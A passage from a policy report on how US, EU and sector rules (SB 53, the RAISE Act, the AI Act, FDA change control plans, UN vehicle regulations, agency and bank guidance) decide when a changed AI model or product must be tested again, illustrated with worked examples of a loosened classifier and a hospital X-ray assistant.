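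The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. Poor answers to people in distress would not count, even if they harmed many people one at a time.

SB 53 does cover some risks before release. A large developer must review its assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can give testers an early checkpoint without first publishing a report.

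### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but wanted changes because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law.

New York's RAISE Act has the same main trigger as California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. As in California, large developers must explain in their frameworks when they consider a model modified enough to require a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely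 with California*. The act does not cover businesses that only build products on other companies' models.

New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the Act. The office could use this power to define "substantial modification", perhaps to include adding tools or weakening safeguards. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power, which concerns federal standards for reporting incidents.

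Neither state requires a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Because these audits aren't tied to releases, they might examine a model months after people started using it. They could still be useful if auditors are allowed to compare the version a company tested with the version it released.

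### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The tests that government institutes in the US and Britain run before release are voluntary. Developers often give CAISI, the US institute, versions with reduced or no safeguards, but CAISI can't require them to provide the final snapshot or to resubmit the model after a change. UK AISI is in a similar position. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led work on the EU Code pointed out that UK AISI had no regulation to enforce.

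In the 2024 tests of o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes shared their findings with each model's developer before release. NIST calls the findings on o1 preliminary and says more time and resources could have expanded them. UK AISI chose not to publish its biological findings on o1.

Testing periods have since remained short. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025, six of them business days, according to miclchen. It had three business days to test Opus 4.6, and CAISI had one week for each model. These periods were all well below the Code's 20 business days, although the Code does not set a timetable for voluntary government tests.

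On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can review a company's controls without testing any of its models, so these commitments do not by themselves guarantee anyone access to the model version it releases.

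### A new tool and a weaker classifier

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer has signed the EU Code and sells its products in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. In January 2027, it tests the model's hacking abilities and decides the risk is acceptable because its classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests.

Before launching the model in February, the developer leaves its weights unchanged but gives it a tool for running code on remote servers. The developer also loosens the classifier because early users complained about unnecessary blocks. The classifier now lets through 20% of harmful requests, up from 5%.

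| Rule | If the developer makes the changes before launch | If it makes them a month after launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: assess the new configuration before it goes on the market | Clearly triggered | Clearly triggered, because the case for release relied on the old classifier |
| AI Act, if the developer had not signed the Code | Duty to evaluate clearly triggered; unclear whether the January tests are enough | Unclear |
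| Commission's threshold for modifying a model | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: publish a report | Clearly triggered by the new model | Unclear, because the change may not be "substantial" |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: test again | Unclear; depends on the developer's framework | Unclear; depends on the developer's framework |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audit | Not triggered; audits start in 2028 | Not triggered; audits start in 2028 |
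| Government testing and the White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty |

Under the Code, the developer would have to test hacking again with the new tool, test the new classifier against attacks, and decide whether the risk was still acceptable. It wouldn't have to repeat every test. For example, the January chemistry results could still stand if the tool and the classifier don't affect the model's knowledge of chemistry. The duty would be less clear if the developer had shown in January that the model was safe without any classifier. Loosening the classifier would then barely weaken the case for release, and only the new tool might require further tests.

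In California, the developer would have to publish a report at launch, but could base it on the January tests if its framework allowed this. If it published the 95% figure as a description of the product, knowing that the product now blocked only 80%, it would probably struggle to argue that it had made the statement in good faith.

The result changes again if a customer adds the tool. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the customer, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. It also hasn't used any training compute that could count towards the Commission's threshold. The original developer might not know that the tool exists, and would have to reassess the model under the Code only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that this use materially undermined its case for release.

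## What product and sector rules require

A company that adds a tool to another company's model may fall outside the laws on frontier developers, but product and sector rules can still apply to it. These rules depend on what the product is for, not on how much computing power was used to train the model. The company seeks approval, or declares that it complies, for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A new purpose or a large enough change requires new evidence.

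In the notation B = f(M, S, C), such an approval covers one combination of M, S and C. A developer's general tests don't specify the context. Suppose one hospital uses a model to shorten letters and another uses it to decide which patients can safely go home. A regulator would treat these as different products even though the weights are the same, and good summaries would not be evidence that the model's discharge decisions are safe.

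Rules based on intended purpose suit products whose maker can state what they are for. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the idea comes from product safety law and fits ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot badly because they have no specific purpose.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems as well as for general-purpose models. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit or deciding on benefits. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, including many medical devices, or safety components of such products.

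Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

A system's intended purpose determines what its provider has to test. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Sales material helps define it, as do instructions and technical documents. If a company's manual describes a tool for drafting letters but the company advertises it for ranking job applicants, it can't rely on the manual alone to establish the intended purpose.

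The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. According to the longer extract in *Article 9 Risk Management System*, they must also choose suitable metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For a recruitment tool, one threshold could be the largest acceptable gap between the rates at which it wrongly rejects men and women. Setting the threshold first stops the provider from adjusting it to fit the result.

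The article doesn't require the last test to use the final build. But the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, in a process called conformity assessment, so it would have to justify relying on tests of an early checkpoint. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Of all the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside body to do it.

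### Changes, planned and unplanned

After release, the provider needs a new assessment if it makes a "substantial modification". By the Act's definition, a change is substantial in either of two cases:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it affects compliance with the requirements;
- it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The new assessment is necessary even if the modified system stays with its current user, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

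The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool would probably affect its decisions more than a new operating system would. The recital is broader than the Act's definition of "substantial modification", because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance "is affected". White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises "substantial modification" as one of several core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises new questions.

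The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, described them in its technical documents and had them assessed at the start. For example, a recruitment tool could adjust itself to new data every month within set limits.

A provider that replaces the whole model can't easily call the replacement continued learning. It might still rely on the general definition, which excludes changes that affect compliance if the provider planned them in the original assessment. A promise to "upgrade the model from time to time" would probably not be enough, because nobody can assess an unspecified model.

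The high-risk rules also give providers a reason to launch systems before the rules start to apply and to put off improvements afterwards. A system already on the market on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

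### Testing in real conditions

The Act lets providers test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market. The Commission defines such a test as a temporary test of the system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The provider needs a plan that covers the methods, places, people and duration. Article 60 generally requires informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

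The Omnibus extended the option to run such trials from the listed uses to regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets member states set up similar schemes for products under separate laws, including vehicles. A trial can show how people respond to a system, as the Penda studies did in Nairobi, but the results apply most directly to the places and people in the trial plan.

### Who becomes the provider

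The testing duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system, which may not have trained the model inside it. A company that builds a recruitment product on a general model and sells it under its own name is the provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that companies can also become providers by modifying an existing system or model. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A town council that set up an ordinary chatbot to decide benefit claims could become a provider this way.

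In that case, the Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine it if it doesn't. But the requirement doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that in its terms, and the council would then have to test the system without any right to the company's help.

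When a company supplies a model that another company builds into a high-risk system, a separate provision requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. This provision doesn't include the opt-out, although a supplier can presumably still refuse to supply the model.

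### Intended use and change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has developed the clearest method for approving changes in advance, which it explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Congress had given it explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. The method works as follows:

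1. The manufacturer states the device's intended use and submits evidence that it is safe and effective for that use.
2. In the same application, it describes the specific changes it expects to make.
3. It sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, any retraining, the tests, the scores the new version must reach and the way users will receive the update.
4. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.
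5. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application.
6. When the manufacturer later makes a planned change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, it can release the update without another application. If it fails, the plan does not authorise the release.

Planned changes must normally keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to retrain software that finds strokes on brain scans, but it couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours.

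An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides a person in positioning an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. In one study, eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used the software, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images. The results were evidence about people taking heart images with the software, and even good images would not have supported a claim that it could diagnose heart disease by itself.

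General chatbots can fall outside this system because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis. The FDA's authority depends largely on what the maker intends and claims, even though a chatbot can give someone describing chest pain much the same answer as a medical product would. A company that sold the same model as a tool for detecting heart attacks would need authorisation for that use.

US law also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software for some tools that give a single recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. A general chatbot used by patients avoids review mainly because of its stated purpose, even though the randomised trial in Britain found that people made poor decisions with chatbots.

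### Roads, weather and speed

Car makers define the limits of an automated driving system by its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, such as types of road, weather and speeds. A car that drives itself safely on a dry motorway may be unsafe in a snowy town, and no one could tell this from its motorway record.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, shows how such a domain can grow. The first version, from 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. In January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car needs about 4.7 times the distance to stop at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h (130² / 60²). Testing that the system sees far enough ahead at 60 km/h therefore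 doesn't establish that it does at 130 km/h.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates. A manufacturer must first obtain a three-year certificate for its procedures for managing updates. Before each update, it must work out whether the new software affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as steering or braking. If so, it must ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before releasing the update.

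The UN rules also provide for an identification number that links a car's software to its approval, so an inspector can compare the software in use with the approved version. None of the nine AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave outsiders an equivalent way to match a model to its evaluation. The United States does not apply the UN rules, and manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

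### When mileage misleads

Even accurate records from real roads can mislead people who ignore the conditions in which the cars were driven. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people often treat data collected for regulators as a fair comparison between systems. One example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars recorded how often the automated system stopped driving and how far the cars had travelled. The state did not intend the reports to be used as a ranking. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate could reflect an easy route.

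An invented example with two companies shows how large the error can be.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 900,000 | 200,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 9 (1 per 100,000 miles) | 1 (1 per 200,000 miles) |
| City miles | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| City disengagements | 10 (1 per 10,000 miles) | 40 (1 per 20,000 miles) |
| Total in 1 million miles | 19 | 41 |

Company B has half as many disengagements per mile as Company A on both kinds of road, but more than twice as many in total because it drives mostly in the city. A city council that chose Company A for its lower total would get the system that does worse on city streets.

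US crash reports have a similar weakness. The national road safety agency collects them to spot dangerous incidents, and they don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Some are unverified, and several may describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars avoided part of the problem by comparing their crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but only for matching roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

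They propose that anyone who wants to use such data first write an "evaluation contract". It would specify the capability, the amount of use, the conditions covered, how people recorded events and who controlled the data. The method is untested, and they accept that its value outside driving needs further study.

### Federal agencies and banks

US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI even when they buy it from someone else. The White House Office of Management and Budget set this requirement in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

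Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and assess its likely impact. After launch, it must monitor the system, train its staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using systems that didn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it doesn't supply the missing public evidence about military and intelligence uses.

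The memorandum also covers cases where an agency does not have access to the weights or data. The agency must then use other methods, such as sending the system questions and examining its answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Sending questions usually gives better evidence about the deployed configuration, because the agency can test the same service its staff will use. If the vendor runs the test, the agency also has to confirm which version the vendor tested.

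NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) similarly recommends that organisations of all kinds demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and document how far the results generalise. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass marks, so each organisation has to decide for itself how similar the conditions must be and what error rate it can accept.

In 2011, US regulators issued comparable guidance, known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to validate the models they use for decisions such as lending. Regulators expected people independent of a model's developers to check the reasoning behind it, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. They also expected a bank that bought a model to validate it for its own customers and products, and again after a material change.

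Regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the general approach but excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but may not cover a language model that drafts the decision. A bank using the language model must still manage risk and obey lending law, but has less specific guidance on how to test that model.

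Kim and colleagues classify both NIST's framework and SR 11-7 as tools designed mainly for an organisation's own use. These tools can make a bank or an agency test the right thing, but don't by themselves produce evidence that outsiders can check.

### A hospital's assistant gets a new model

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that examines chest X-rays and warns doctors about collapsed lungs. A small vendor built it on a general model from a large developer. The vendor has approval to sell it for use with adults, and the approval includes a plan for moving to newer versions of the model.

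Under the plan, the vendor must test each new version on the same 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs. The new version may miss no more than 5% overall and no more than 10% in any listed group. The plan sets a similar limit on false alarms. One group is X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

| | Old version missed | New version missed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
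| All 1,000 X-rays | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) | 5% |
| 200 from portable machines | 12 (6%) | 24 (12%) | 10% |
| 800 from fixed machines | 28 (3.5%) | 6 (0.75%) | 10% |

The new version is better overall, and the developer's own tests may also show an improvement. But it misses twice as many collapsed lungs as the old version on images from portable machines. It therefore doesn't meet the plan's requirements, and the vendor can't release it under the existing approval.

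| Who | If the new version had passed | Because it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs its general tests and gives the vendor the agreed information and access | The same; it has no general duty to test X-rays |
| Vendor | Records the results, updates its documents and releases the new version | Fixes the fault and repeats the tests, or applies for a new approval |
| Regulator or outside assessor | Doesn't review the change before release | Reviews new evidence if the vendor applies |
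| Hospital | Checks the update with its own machines and watches for problems | Keeps the old version for as long as it is available |

The hospital's check would often be good practice more than a legal duty. In the EU, hospitals using high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions and monitor the systems, but they generally won't have to repeat the vendor's tests. A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have more duties, because M-25-21 applies to federal agencies. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model shows why any hospital might want its own performance figures.

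All of this depends on the vendor knowing that the model has changed. Otherwise the hospital could be using an untested product under an old approval. The vendor therefore needs a pinned snapshot rather than an alias, and a contract that requires notice of changes to the software around the weights.

The hospital can also cause the mismatch itself if it starts using the assistant for children, which changes the purpose without changing the software. In the EU, the hospital could then become the provider and need a new assessment. In the United States, doctors may generally use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose, so it would mostly be up to the hospital to decide whether to test it. If a doctor instead pastes the X-ray into a general chatbot, device law may not require any company to test the chatbot for that use.

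### Slower updates

Developers can object that approval by purpose keeps worse software in use. In the example, the new version would have found 10 more of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, and patients X-rayed on fixed machines would have benefited immediately. Delay can also leave a product with no approved model. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old version. If the vendor needs 30 days for testing and a new review then takes 90, the vendor would have no approved version for the last 60 of those 120 days.

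Approving plans in advance resolves much of this objection. If the new version passes, the vendor needs only the 30 days for testing and can switch well before the old version is no longer available. If it fails, as here, the delay protects the sickest patients. The vendor could also ask for approval to use the new version only with fixed machines and keep the old one for portable machines in the meantime.

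The method works less well when a developer replaces its model with a very different one. The vendor can specify a test in advance, but it can't describe every way an unknown model might fail, and the FDA expects planned changes to be specific. A regulator could reasonably allow minor versions under a plan and require a full review for a new generation. The vendor would then need the developer to keep the old snapshot available at least until the review ends, and it can negotiate this before it builds the product.
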